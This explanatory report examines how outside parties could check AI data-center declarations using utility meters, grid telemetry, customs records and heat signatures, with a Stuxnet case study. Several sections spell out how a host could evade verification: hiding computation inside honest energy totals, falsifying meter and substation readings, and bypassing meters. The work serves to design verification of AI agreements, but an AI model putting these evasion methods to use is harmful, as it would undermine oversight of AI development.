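# Checking AI data-center activity with signals outside the operator's control

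## What is being checked, and which signals lie outside the operator's control?

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses thousands of specialized chips for developing and running AI systems. Several research groups have proposed that companies or states should report what they do with these sites, and that someone else should check the reports. Suppose a company declares 50,000 AI chips at one site and reports that it spent all of last month using them to answer customers' requests. A regulator or a rival government wants to know whether that is true. The company can hand over its power readings, server logs and the output of its management software, but it controls all of these, so their agreement with the declaration is weak evidence that the declaration is true.

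The host runs the data center and reports on it, and the verifier is the outside party that checks the report. A verifier who does not trust the host's instruments needs outside signals, which are measurements or records that someone makes outside the host's facility and systems, such as an electricity utility's billing data, a customs entry, or a satellite photograph. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists the amount of computing resources and their allocation among the things outsiders could verify today or soon. It adds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

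The company's declaration makes three kinds of claims: how many chips it has, how much calculation they did, and what the calculation was for. Chips are physical objects that can be counted. Calculation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of that year's most powerful systems at roughly 10^25 FLOP and discusses agreements that would forbid training runs above some such threshold. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, while inference runs the finished model to produce outputs. The company in the example claims to have done only inference. Under an agreement that limits training, this claim about purpose would matter most, but purpose is also the hardest of the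 three to detect from outside the building.

### From delivered chips to rejected heat

Computing on this scale is a physical process, and each stage interacts with the world outside the site. The first stage is the delivery of chips, which arrive by truck, often after crossing a border. Sellers, shippers and customs offices keep records of them. The number of chips delivered limits how much the site can compute, though chips can also sit unused for a year.

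IT power is the electricity drawn by the servers, storage and network equipment. Facility power is everything the site draws, including cooling, lighting and the losses in transformers and backup systems. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's energy divided by the IT equipment's energy over the same period. Suppose each of the 50,000 chips draws 1.5 kilowatts when busy, including its share of the server and network around it. IT power is then 75 megawatts. With a PUE of 1.2, facility power is 90 megawatts, and the extra 15 megawatts go to cooling and other loads and losses. The verifier wants to know IT power, but a meter at the site boundary measures facility power, so the verifier has to convert the reading using a PUE that usually comes from the host.

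Capacity is the most power or cooling that a site could use, as opposed to what it is using. A company might have built a site for 100 megawatts of IT power and 130 megawatts in total. Dividing the total by the IT power gives the peak PUE, here 1.3, which tends to be higher than the ordinary PUE because designers size the cooling for the hottest day of the year. Permits, grid connections and photographs of cooling equipment are mostly evidence of capacity, and a site with 130 megawatts of capacity may be drawing 90 megawatts or 10.

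The chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat. Each operation switches transistors by moving small electric charges through materials that resist the flow and warm up. A trained model is a pattern of stored numbers, and that pattern holds a negligible share of the energy the chips used to produce it. The fans and pumps do mechanical work, but friction soon turns that into heat as well. So a data center that draws 90 megawatts must release about 90 megawatts of heat, averaged over a day or so.

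That heat leaves by air or by water. Fans can blow it off radiators on the roof or beside the building, cooling towers can remove it by evaporating water, or the host can discharge warm water into a river, a lake or a district heating network. Each route leaves different evidence, such as an overhead thermal image or a water company's bill. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed sites, since the heat of so many chips is hard to hide.

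Outside signals are attractive mainly because a host that computes must draw power and, by conservation of energy, must release it as heat. Estimating how many FLOP a given amount of energy can support is harder, and Wasil and colleagues expect only a coarse conversion. These signals are also very little help in determining the computation's purpose, since a megawatt-hour of training produces as much heat as a megawatt-hour of inference. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that even tamper-detecting power meters fixed to the hardware cannot verify internal details of the computation.

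### Stuxnet and the inspectors' counts

Operators' instruments can go wrong in the way a verifier would fear, and the best-documented case comes from nuclear safeguards. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, attacked the industrial controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant separates uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, which Iran had piped together in groups of 164 called cascades.

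*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security firm Symantec, analyzes the oldest known version of the Stuxnet malware. The code waited about a month until the plant was running steadily. It then recorded the incoming sensor signals and replayed them while it closed the valves on most of the centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reports that the recording lasted 21 seconds and looped until the attack ended. Gas pressure would rise while the control-room screens and automatic alarms continued to receive normal values.

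A later version, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors instead. Its code was cruder and simply suspended the legitimate control program. Most accounts wrongly attribute the replay to this version too, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. Any screen showing rotor speeds would have taken them from the controller's memory, which was no longer being updated, so it would have kept showing the last normal values. The rotors actually went from 63,000 revolutions per minute to as much as 84,600 or, in an attack about a month later, down towards 120 and back up. Langner thinks that staff in the hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their protective headsets. The code could not alter this noise, which was a physical by-product of the attack.

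Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, were keeping their own count. On 2 November 2009, according to IAEA (2009), Iran was feeding gas into 3,936 centrifuges and had installed another 4,756, which makes 8,692. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) gives 8,610 installed and 3,772 in use on 29 January 2010. The total had fallen by 82, less than one percent, and nobody would have raised an alarm over that. The breakdown by cascade was another matter. Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11 of the 18 cascades of one unit, had emptied one cascade in another unit, and was busy emptying a second. (The figure of 8,610 equals 52 full cascades and half of one more, so it evidently still included the disconnected machines.)

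Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred from IAEA reports that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That is over a tenth of the plant's peak number within a few months, whereas officials close to the agency spoke of ordinary failure rates of up to ten percent a year. Warrick of the Washington Post, in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*, describes how the agency could track the removals. Its cameras covered each of the plant's portals, and inspectors later looked at every item that had passed through. Two European diplomats with access to the files put the number at 900 to 1,000. The two estimates agree, but they are not independent because both rest on IAEA data.

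The replay of normal readings belonged to the earlier version of Stuxnet, and McDonald and colleagues consider it unclear whether that version succeeded at all. The machines were removed in the period of the later version, so the evidence does not quite show that the screens replayed normal readings while the inspectors counted broken machines. Nor has anyone proved that Stuxnet broke them. Langner concedes that the problems of 2009 could have had a completely different cause, and Albright and colleagues call the malware a reasonable explanation about which questions remain. It seems safe to conclude, more narrowly, that whoever controlled the controllers could also control what they reported, and that this gave them no control over the agency's cameras. The inspectors could count crates without knowing what control equipment the plant used. According to an official whom Albright and colleagues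 cite, Iran had never let them see that equipment in enough detail to identify it.

Natanz differs from a data center in two ways. At Natanz, the false readings deceived the operators, whereas a verifier of AI computing worries that the host will produce false readings, which would require no malware. The agency's cameras were also on site, at the plant's doors, by agreement with Iran but outside its control. Satellites and utility records give a much more distant view, and they don't allow an inspector to walk up to a crate and look in.

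### Who holds the record, what the host can change, and what else fits

Three questions separate good outside signals from poor ones. The first is who owns the sensor or keeps the record, which is a matter of degree. At Natanz, the International Atomic Energy Agency had its own cameras, but to check how much gas Iran had fed into the cascades, it relied on the operator's load cells, a kind of electronic scale, after an independent calibration. A utility's meter belongs to neither side, but the utility may depend on the host as one of its largest customers. If the host is a government, it may also own the grid company and the customs service, so several signals that look separate could fail together from a single cause.

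Even when the record is accurate, the host can change the physical quantity being measured. A host that generates power on site and uses it there, without passing it through the utility's meter, can do a lot of computing with a modest electricity bill. Wasil and colleagues list similar ways to evade other signals: placing the data center inside a power plant, building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or using locally made or older chips to stay out of customs data. Raising a reading is usually easier than lowering it, because even pointless calculations draw power and give off heat.

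Whatever its motives, Iran also changed the quantity being measured. Its engineers replaced broken centrifuges so fast that production of enriched uranium rose during the months when the machines were failing. One diplomat told Warrick that they were determined to keep any drop in production out of the agency's reports. An inspector who watched only the plant's output would have had accurate figures but would not have known that centrifuges were failing.

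An authentic reading can still have more than one explanation, and making the sensor more secure does not help determine which is correct. The cameras at Natanz accurately recorded crates leaving the plant, but the inspectors who examined the machines could not establish why they had failed. Iranian officials said they were replacing centrifuges that had stood idle for months and needed refurbishing. Sabotage, bad manufacturing and overdue maintenance could all have produced similar footage.

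The same holds for the company with 50,000 chips. If the utility's records show a steady 90 megawatts, they match the declaration, but they would also match 60,000 chips drawing 1.25 kilowatts each, 50,000 chips that spent the month on training, or a hall of ordinary servers running no AI. If the records show 40 megawatts, that is too little for 50,000 busy chips, so either many of them were idle or some power reached the site without passing through the meter. If the verifier can rule out other supplies, the claim fails. Outside signals are generally better at contradicting a report than at confirming one, but even a contradiction is only as strong as the verifier's grounds for ruling out other explanations.

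### Declared sites and undeclared ones

All of this assumes that the verifier knows where the data center is. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish making sure that the use of known data centers is accounted for from making sure that nobody has hidden ones. Wasil and colleagues draw a similar line between unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers. For a declared site, the verifier has an address and a stated number to test, and can ask about the meter and photograph the roof. Finding an undeclared site means searching a whole country for a building that may look like a warehouse or a factory, with no stated number to compare against. What follows is mainly about declared sites.

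For known data centers, Baker and colleagues most trust security features on the chips, devices attached to the chips, including power meters inside the building, and information from people, gathered through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. They rank satellite images among the less robust supplements. That ranking looks right wherever the host allows the devices. But many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and a host may refuse them. Wasil and colleagues class remote sensing, energy monitoring and customs data as methods that a state can use without the other side's approval, which is a practical reason to ask how much these signals can reveal.

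Accurate accounting at a known site does not rule out an unknown one. In September 2009, while the International Atomic Energy Agency was counting centrifuges at Natanz, Iran informed it of another enrichment plant under construction near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran said it had chosen the site in 2007, but the agency had information from several sources alleging that design work had begun in 2006.

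## How much computing can a known amount of electricity support?

Suppose a verifier has a trustworthy figure for the total electricity a declared site used over three months, and the host reports how many FLOP it performed in that time. To compare the two, the verifier must convert energy into FLOP, and each step of the conversion needs a number that describes equipment or work inside the building. The host supplies most of these numbers, so even with a perfect outside measurement of energy, the estimate of computing depends partly on what the host reports.

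### From kilowatt-hours to FLOP

Dividing facility energy by the PUE gives the energy used by IT equipment. Some of that goes to storage, network switches and ordinary servers that do no AI computing. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research organization's public database of AI data centers, accounts for this equipment with an IT overhead, the ratio of all IT power to the power of the AI servers. Epoch AI sets this ratio at 1.14 for every type of chip, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for one of its server systems.

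The energy that remains went to the AI servers. A server holds several AI chips along with ordinary processors, memory and fans, and the manufacturer publishes its rated power. Dividing the servers' energy by the server power per chip gives the number of chip-hours. Multiplying that by the chip's peak speed gives the most FLOP the chips could have performed. Real jobs run well below the peak, because chips wait for data and for each other, so the last step multiplies by compute utilization, the share of the peak speed that the job achieved. Altogether, with energy in joules and power in watts:

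FLOP = facility energy ÷ (PUE × 1.14) × (peak FLOP per second per chip ÷ server power per chip) × compute utilization

The energy figure comes from outside the site. A verifier who knows which chips are in the hall can get their peak speed and rated power from the manufacturer's data sheets. The host normally supplies the power usage effectiveness (PUE) and utilization figures.

Data sheets can also overstate the relevant speed by a factor of two. Nvidia usually quotes speeds "with sparsity", a technique that skips some of the multiplications by zero, but most jobs don't use it. For the H100, the Nvidia chip in the example below, Epoch AI therefore halves the published 3.958 × 10^15 operations per second to 1.979 × 10^15. This is the speed for 8-bit numbers, which most of the largest training runs now use, as far as Epoch AI knows.

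### 100,000 H100s for 90 days

An example site runs 100,000 H100s around the clock for 90 days. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) gives the rated power of an eight-chip H100 server as 10.2 kilowatts. That is 1.275 kilowatts per chip, or about 128 megawatts for all the servers. Multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives 145 megawatts of IT power.

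Epoch AI estimates the peak power of such a site by multiplying IT power by a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. The site would need a capacity of 174 or 203 megawatts, depending on its operator. Energy use over 90 days depends on the ordinary PUE, which varies a good deal between companies. Epoch AI's notes give an average of 1.09 for Google in 2025 and 1.44 for sites of at least 30 megawatts in an industry survey. At an assumed ordinary PUE of 1.2, which is between those averages, the facility draws an average of 174 megawatts and uses 377 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over the 2,160 hours.

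The chips have a combined peak speed of about 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second, and 90 days last 7.8 million seconds, so at full speed they would perform 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Actual compute utilization depends on the job and on the skill of the host's engineers. At an assumed 40 percent, the total is 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 1.6 × 10^24 for each gigawatt-hour at the site boundary. The total is about 60 times the 10^25 FLOP at which an agreement might cap a single training run.

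### What busy chips actually draw

In the example, every server draws its rated power for three months, which real servers don't do. Vercellino and colleagues, at a US national laboratory, recorded the power of H100 servers ten times a second as the servers trained and fine-tuned models and answered requests. Each server holds four H100s and is rated at 3.52 kilowatts, counting only the H100s and the ordinary processors. When the researchers served a language model to a steady stream of simulated users, the draw leveled off at about 2.8 kilowatts, or 80 percent of the rating. An earlier study they cite found that eight-chip servers peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during training, 18 percent below their rating.

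Vercellino and colleagues then used their recordings to simulate whole facilities for a year. In a facility with 10 megawatts of servers running training and fine-tuning jobs, power never rose above about 7.3 megawatts, even when every server was occupied. A 1-megawatt inference facility peaked at 0.8 megawatts. The simulations leave out cooling and use jobs from only one laboratory, but they still seem a better guide than rated power to how much power a busy site draws.

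If the servers in the example draw 80 percent of their rating, the site uses 301 GWh for the same 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A verifier who assumed they drew their full rating would count only 80,000 of the 100,000 busy chips. That assumption errs in the host's favor, although it looks cautious.

Energy use also rises more slowly than the amount of work done. An idle server in these tests drew 420 watts, 12 percent of its rated power. In the simulated 10-megawatt facility, raising the share of occupied servers from 20 to 80 percent quadrupled the number of jobs per day but raised average power only from 2.4 to 5.9 megawatts, a factor of 2.5. A gigawatt-hour therefore supported about 1.6 times as much work at 80 percent occupancy as at 20 percent.

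A verifier with no energy reading could start from the site's capacity and guess how heavily the host uses it. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues had to do this for 403 large American sites in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). Their scenarios put the average load between 48 and 70 percent of capacity, with a central value of 58 percent. These figures rest partly on modeling, and most of the sites were not built for AI. Even so, the highest figure is almost 1.5 times the lowest, so capacity is a poor substitute for an energy reading.

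### Which input matters most

The table holds the site's energy at 377 GWh and changes one input from the example at a time. The utilization range is an assumption, and the newest chip is assumed to do twice as many operations per joule as the H100. The figure for the A100, the H100's predecessor, comes from the two chips' published speeds and rated power.

| Input | Range | FLOP from 377 GWh | High ÷ low |
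|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.44 to 1.09 | 5.1 to 6.8 × 10^26 | 1.3 |
| Server draw as a share of rated power | 100% to 73% | 6.2 to 8.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 |
| Compute utilization | 30% to 50% | 4.6 to 7.7 × 10^26 | 1.7 |
| Number format | 16-bit to 8-bit | 3.1 to 6.2 × 10^26 | 2.0 |
| Chip generation | A100 to twice the H100's efficiency | 3.4 to 12 × 10^26 | 3.6 |

If the verifier doesn't know which chips are in the hall, chip generation is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate. It is also the input the verifier has the best chance of establishing by other means, such as delivery records. Once the chip is known, number format and utilization matter most. Both depend on the job and can't be determined from total kilowatt-hours. The meter's accuracy hardly matters by comparison.

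Arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits uses less circuitry, so each operation takes less energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ran the same matrix multiplication in five formats on an A100. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers cut the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. With the format held fixed, the numbers that took the most energy to multiply used 1.88 times as much as zeros, which took the least because a transistor uses little energy when its input doesn't change. Whether the data was kept close to the arithmetic units or further away made a difference of only 4 percent, though Kimpson and colleagues expect a larger one for jobs that move more data. All these differences arise on one chip, so a verifier who has counted every chip still doesn't know the energy per operation.

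Two servers drawing the same power may be doing different amounts of work, so power draw is an imperfect measure of utilization. In the serving tests by Vercellino and colleagues, average power leveled off at about 2.9 kilowatts before the load reached 100 requests a second, but text output kept rising, at a slowing rate, up to about 1,000 requests a second.

At an honest site, some of these errors would cancel. If they all fall in the same direction, the first three rows alone could put the estimate anywhere from 3.8 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, a factor of three, even when the chip and number format are known. This range is probably a little too wide, because chips tend to draw more power at higher utilization. But a dishonest host chooses its own utilization and reports its own PUE, and it will choose them so that the errors don't cancel.

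### How large a run fits inside the error

The total error left after all the steps determines how much undeclared computing could go unnoticed. If the host declares the 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP of the example and the total error is 1 percent, an extra 3.8 GWh would not stand out. That is enough to run 1,000 more chips for the 90 days and perform 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 60 percent of a 10^25 FLOP threshold. With an error of 10 percent, the undeclared run could use 10,000 chips and reach 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

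Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its figures for IT power, many of which are based on photographs of cooling equipment, are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the true value were 1.4 times the estimate, there could be 40,000 more chips than estimated, enough for a training run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is two and a half times the threshold of 10^26 operations above which US Executive Order 14110, in force from 2023 to early 2025, required companies to report the models they trained.

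A given percentage also represents more computing at a larger site or over a longer period. One percent of a full year's computing at the same site is about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Monitoring for longer averages out random noise in the readings, but it doesn't correct a PUE that is wrong by 5 percent.

An outside verifier probably cannot get the total error down to 1 percent. The meter might be that accurate, but the verifier would have to know the PUE, the chips' actual power draw and the utilization equally well. Even an error of 10 percent would require the host to disclose at least some of these. An outsider with a good meter and published defaults for everything else would probably be off by a factor of about 1.4, and by more if the host is trying to mislead.

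### A ceiling without a floor

Computing requires electricity, so a known amount of energy puts a ceiling on how much computing a host could have done. The actual amount may be lower, because the host can also use power without calculating anything useful. To find the ceiling for the 377 GWh, the verifier assumes the best case for the host: all the electricity goes to the AI servers, with none used for cooling or other equipment, and the chips run at 100 percent of their peak speed while drawing their rated power. The result is 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, 3.4 times the central estimate.

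This ceiling depends on the assumed efficiency of the chips. If the host has secretly installed chips that do twice as much computing per joule, the ceiling doubles to 4.2 × 10^27. Servers that draw less than their rating would also raise it. To be safe, the verifier has to assume the host has the most efficient chips it could have obtained, so the ceiling for the same amount of electricity rises each year as chips improve.

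There is no comparable lower limit. The site could have used the 377 GWh to multiply zeros or run electric heaters. If the H100 servers idle at 12 percent of their rated power, leaving them idle for 90 days would use about 45 GWh.

The energy ceiling works best against hosts that overstate their computing, which few would want to do. If a host claims 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP but the site used only 60 GWh, enough for at most 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the claim is false unless some power bypassed the meter. But a host that breaks an agreement would normally declare too little computing. If it declares 10^26 FLOP and uses 377 GWh, it can say that its chips were idle or badly used for much of the quarter, and the verifier can't disprove this from the energy total.

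The ceiling is still useful if an agreement caps all computing at a site. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP per quarter, a site known to hold only H100s could not have exceeded the cap if it used less than about 180 GWh. A host could show compliance by staying below that figure, but it would leave much of its allowance unused, because 180 GWh supports only about 3 × 10^26 FLOP of ordinary work.

### Hiding work inside an honest total

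The methods of hiding computing described so far require the host to lie about its PUE or its utilization. Kimpson and colleagues examine how much a host could hide from a much better informed verifier. This verifier has a perfect power meter on the chip's supply, knows exactly how many operations the host declared, and can confirm that the declared work ran and in which number format. The last two assumptions establish a minimum amount of computing, which energy measurements alone cannot do.

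The chip's total energy has three parts: the declared operations times their energy per operation, the hidden operations times theirs, and an overhead that the chip draws even when idle. The verifier can raise an alarm only if the total exceeds the most that the declared work could honestly have used. A dishonest host keeps below that limit by making the declared work cheap, for instance by choosing data that flips few transistors, and spends the difference on hidden work:

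hidden operations ≤ [(highest − lowest energy per declared operation) × declared operations + slack in the overhead] ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

On the A100, declared work in a 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The hidden work that used the least energy, 8-bit multiplications of zeros, added only 0.51 picojoules per operation. The gap of 1.09 picojoules per declared operation is therefore enough for about two hidden ones. The overhead leaves room for some more hidden work, because a nominally idle chip can draw from 60 to 101 watts, depending on what it did just before.

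The hidden work also needs time on the chip. If the declared work fills the chip completely, no time is left for hidden work, even though there is energy to spare. Very small declared workloads leave plenty of time but little energy that could be used for hidden work without being noticed. The worst case for the verifier is in between, when the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's time at its published speed. The other 58 percent is free, and 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the hidden operations can amount to 1.16 times everything the chip could have done in the declared format, or nearly three times the declared work. If the hidden work also has to use a 16-bit format, the 1.16 figure drops to 0.66.

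These are upper limits that perhaps no real program could reach, since they assume that the host gets its best case on every count at once. So the researchers also tried to cheat. They ran an honest job for part of a ten-second window on data that takes more energy to process. They then ran a dishonest job with the same number of declared operations on data that takes less energy, plus a hidden 8-bit load. In the mildest version, the two runs used 1,291 and 1,279 joules. The largest hidden load that still passed the test was 0.41 of the chip's full output, almost twice the declared work. For a verifier who has only the meter and the number format, the true limit on this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers on recognizing training from its power pattern, says that energy totals bound computation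 "only weakly against an adversary".

The 0.41 figure is based on hidden operations that use 0.54 picojoules each, almost exactly the energy needed to multiply zeros, which would be useless to someone breaking a treaty. When Kimpson and colleagues ran layers of a real language model on real text, with most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, each operation used at least 2.5 picojoules. At that rate, the energy that supported 0.41 of the chip's output would support about 0.09. Changing only the energy per operation in the formula lowers the upper limit from 1.16 to about 0.40. That is still a lot of hidden work, but it makes the case against energy totals weaker than the headline figures suggest. These lower estimates rest on two configurations of one model, and a determined host might find useful work that takes less energy per operation.

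The verifier can tighten the limit further by repeating the declared work on its own chips and measuring the energy used. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that this would lower the limit from 1.16 to 0.34, if the verifier's chips match the host's to within a few percent. The verifier must also know the clock speed at which the host ran its chips, because chips running at a lower speed also run at a lower voltage and use less energy per operation. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 1, and no reliable method for reading the clock speed is in use today. The limit falls to 0.059 if the verifier repeats the work, knows the clock speed and has a tighter range for the overhead, and if hidden work is restricted to the measured model layers. Most of the remaining limit comes from uncertainty about the overhead.

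These results cover one model of chip, and the energy readings came from the chip's own counter. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock speed, so the real range of energy per operation is probably wider than the one they measured. They also did not extend their results to a whole facility, and multiplying their fractions by 100,000 chips would be wrong. Cooling and electrical losses would add uncertainty to readings from a meter at the site boundary, and the host could choose how to spread declared and hidden work across its machines. The measures that tighten the limit also mostly depend on the host. The verifier needs the host's programs and data to repeat the declared work. To learn the clock speed, it needs a sensor beside the racks, a reading from the chips themselves or an agreed setting.

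## What do utility meters and grid operators' records show?

So far we have assumed that the site's energy use is known. A verifier would normally look for it in the electricity company's billing records, which the company keeps so that it can charge for the power. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, the 377 GWh in the example would cost about $19 million a quarter, and if the meter read low, somebody else would have to make up the difference. The company that runs the network also measures the flow on its lines, mainly to avoid overloading them. Because none of these records were set up to check AI agreements, what they contain is limited, but they may go back to a time before the host had any reason to tamper with them.

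### The meter at the site boundary

The 174-megawatt site in the example would probably connect to a high-voltage line. At 230 kilovolts, each of the line's three conductors would carry about 440 amperes, far too much for a meter. Two kinds of instrument transformer therefore supply the meter with scaled-down copies of the current and voltage. A current transformer is a coil around the conductor that might put out one ampere for every 120 on the line. A voltage transformer might reduce the voltage by a factor of 1,200. The meter multiplies the two small signals thousands of times a second and adds up the results, and the billing system multiplies the total by 120 × 1,200, or 144,000, to recover the actual amount.

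A revenue meter, the meter used for billing, measures power where the utility's network ends and the customer's equipment begins, usually in a substation at the edge of the site. The utility normally owns the meter and its instrument transformers and puts seals on them. But the host may own the land and the substation around them. The utility's staff then need permission to enter and reach equipment that the host's staff walk past every day.

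Seals help protect a meter from tampering, but they don't prevent errors in the calculations applied to its readings. If the billing file lists a current transformer's ratio as 100 when it is really 120, every reading will be a sixth too low, even though the meter, wiring and seals all pass inspection. A verifier should ask to see the ratios on the nameplates and the results of a test in which engineers sent a known current through the whole metering chain.

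The accuracy printed on a meter doesn't include errors from the current and voltage transformers that connect it to the supply. A class 0.2 meter under the American standard ANSI C12.20 is accurate to within 0.2 percent in reference conditions. Transformers used for billing commonly meet class 0.3 of IEEE C57.13, which allows each an error of 0.3 percent at full rating. The total error is 0.8 percent if all three errors fall in the same direction, but 0.5 percent is more typical if they are independent. The current transformer's permitted error doubles at a tenth of its rated current, so a nearly empty site with equipment sized for later growth gets a less accurate reading. Britain's metering code sets a single limit for the meter and transformers combined. For connections above 100 megavolt-amperes (roughly 100 megawatts), the limit is 0.5 percent over most of the range and looser at very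 low loads.

An error of half a percent on 377 GWh is 1.9 GWh, enough to run 500 of the site's 100,000 chips for the quarter. Most of this error stays the same from day to day, so measuring for longer doesn't average it out. It is still small compared with the errors in converting energy to FLOP.

Large customers' meters typically store a total for every 15 or 30 minutes. Ninety days of these readings would show a host filling its halls with servers over several weeks, or shutting a building for a night. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) describes the meter as a deliberately coarse interface. Utilities could serve millions of customers because they didn't need to know which devices were drawing power or why. Because the meter stores only totals, a billing record can't separate AI servers from anything else behind the meter, and detecting patterns that last a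 second or less requires a different instrument.

### Capacity, telemetry and settlement

Before a large site gets power, its developer requests a connection and signs an agreement that sets the most the site may draw. The amount requested is weak evidence even of future capacity, because developers can ask for more than they need, or ask in several places and build in one. In a November 2026 filing, PJM, the grid operator for a region stretching from the East Coast to Chicago, listed "speculative requests" among the problems it wanted to fix, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. Deposits should reduce the number of these requests. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary of proposals from six American grid operators, lists upfront deposits and proof of readiness among the tools they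 share.

Energized capacity, the amount the utility has connected and switched on, is much more useful. If the utility has energized only 60 megawatts, the site cannot have drawn 174 from the grid, regardless of what its owner told investors. Like any capacity figure, though, it is only an upper limit on how much power the site used from the grid.

Control rooms track actual power use through telemetry. Instruments in the substations send them readings of the power flowing through each line and transformer, usually every few seconds. These readings are less accurate than a revenue meter's, but they come from many places the host doesn't own.

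Settlement data come from the electricity market. For each interval, the market operator calculates how much energy each supplier's customers used and charges the supplier for it. Generators want payment for everything they produced, and suppliers don't want to pay for energy their customers never received. If the host got its meter to read 120 megawatts instead of 174, about 117 GWh, worth nearly $6 million, would be unaccounted for over 90 days. The market operator would have to record it as losses or spread the cost among other customers, some of whom would eventually question the charge. These opposing interests protect against tampering better than the seal on the meter does, as long as the parties really are separate companies.

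### How neighboring lines constrain a reading

Electricity networks store almost no energy, so the power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it, plus small losses. In an invented example, lines A and B bring power into the substation that serves the site, and line C carries some of it on to a town. The host, with help from someone at the utility, wants to hide 54 of the 174 megawatts the site uses.

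| Reading (megawatts) | Honest readings | Site meter falsified | Line A falsified too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line A, sent from the far end | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| Line A, arriving at the substation | 212 | 212 | 158 |
| Line B, arriving | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Line C, leaving for the town | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Site meter | 174 | 120 | 120 |
| Missing at the substation | 1 | 55 | 1 |
| Missing along line A | 2 | 2 | 56 |

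With honest readings, the losses are 1 megawatt in the substation and 2 along line A. If only the meter is falsified, the readings imply that 55 megawatts are lost inside the substation, enough to melt equipment. The host's accomplice can hide this by lowering the reading where line A enters the substation, but the instrument at the far end still shows 214 megawatts entering the line. Lowering that reading as well moves the discrepancy to the next substation, and so on until it reaches a power plant or another company's network, where another party meters the power and expects to be paid for it.

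The check can also substitute for a missing meter reading. The three line readings at the substation give a site load of 212 + 93 − 130 − 1 = 174 megawatts. If each reading is accurate to 1 percent, an assumed but plausible figure, the error in the load is about 3 megawatts when the reading errors are independent and a little over 4 when they all add up, or about 2 percent of the load. Grid operators already make this comparison for the whole network every few minutes, using software called a state estimator. It calculates the set of flows that best fits all the readings and flags readings that fit badly.

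Someone who controls enough of the readings can change them together so that they still balance and the software detects no error. The method also gives only the total load of all customers supplied from the same substation. If a factory shares the substation, the verifier has to subtract the factory's load, and any error in that figure carries over to the estimate for the data center.

### When 1,500 megawatts left the grid in Virginia

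At least three times since July 2024, more than a thousand megawatts of data-center load in Virginia have disconnected from the grid without warning. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes the first in its *Incident Review*. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Automatic controls tried to switch the line back on three times from each end, but the short circuit returned each time. The voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds, to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, for at most 66 milliseconds each time.

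About 1,500 megawatts of load disappeared from the grid when the data centers' own protection systems switched them to backup power. The utility's equipment had disconnected none of it. When the voltage dips, batteries take over almost instantly, and many systems return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Others count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, keep the site on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts dropped off the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The loss of demand raised the grid's frequency from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and the frequency took about four minutes to settle.

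The grid's instruments recorded the drop without any help from the data centers. A sudden drop like this also measures a site's load at a moment the host did not choose. The fall in power flowing to the site equals what it was drawing just before if it disconnects completely, and is only a minimum if part of it stays connected. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 26 disturbances in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025 in which large cryptocurrency sites dropped between 17 and 95 percent of their load.

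NERC's telemetry could show how much load had dropped and when, but NERC had to ask the data centers' owners to explain the drop, which is how it learned about the counting schemes. During the hours that followed, the utility's meters would have read close to zero for halls full of servers that were presumably still working, since the backup equipment is there to keep them running.

Short generator runs hardly affect a quarterly energy total. If the example site ran on its generators for four hours, the meter would miss 0.7 GWh, or 0.2 percent of the quarter's energy. A host that wanted to hide 54 megawatts by running diesel generators continuously would need roughly ten tanker trucks of fuel a day, and that much traffic would be hard to explain.

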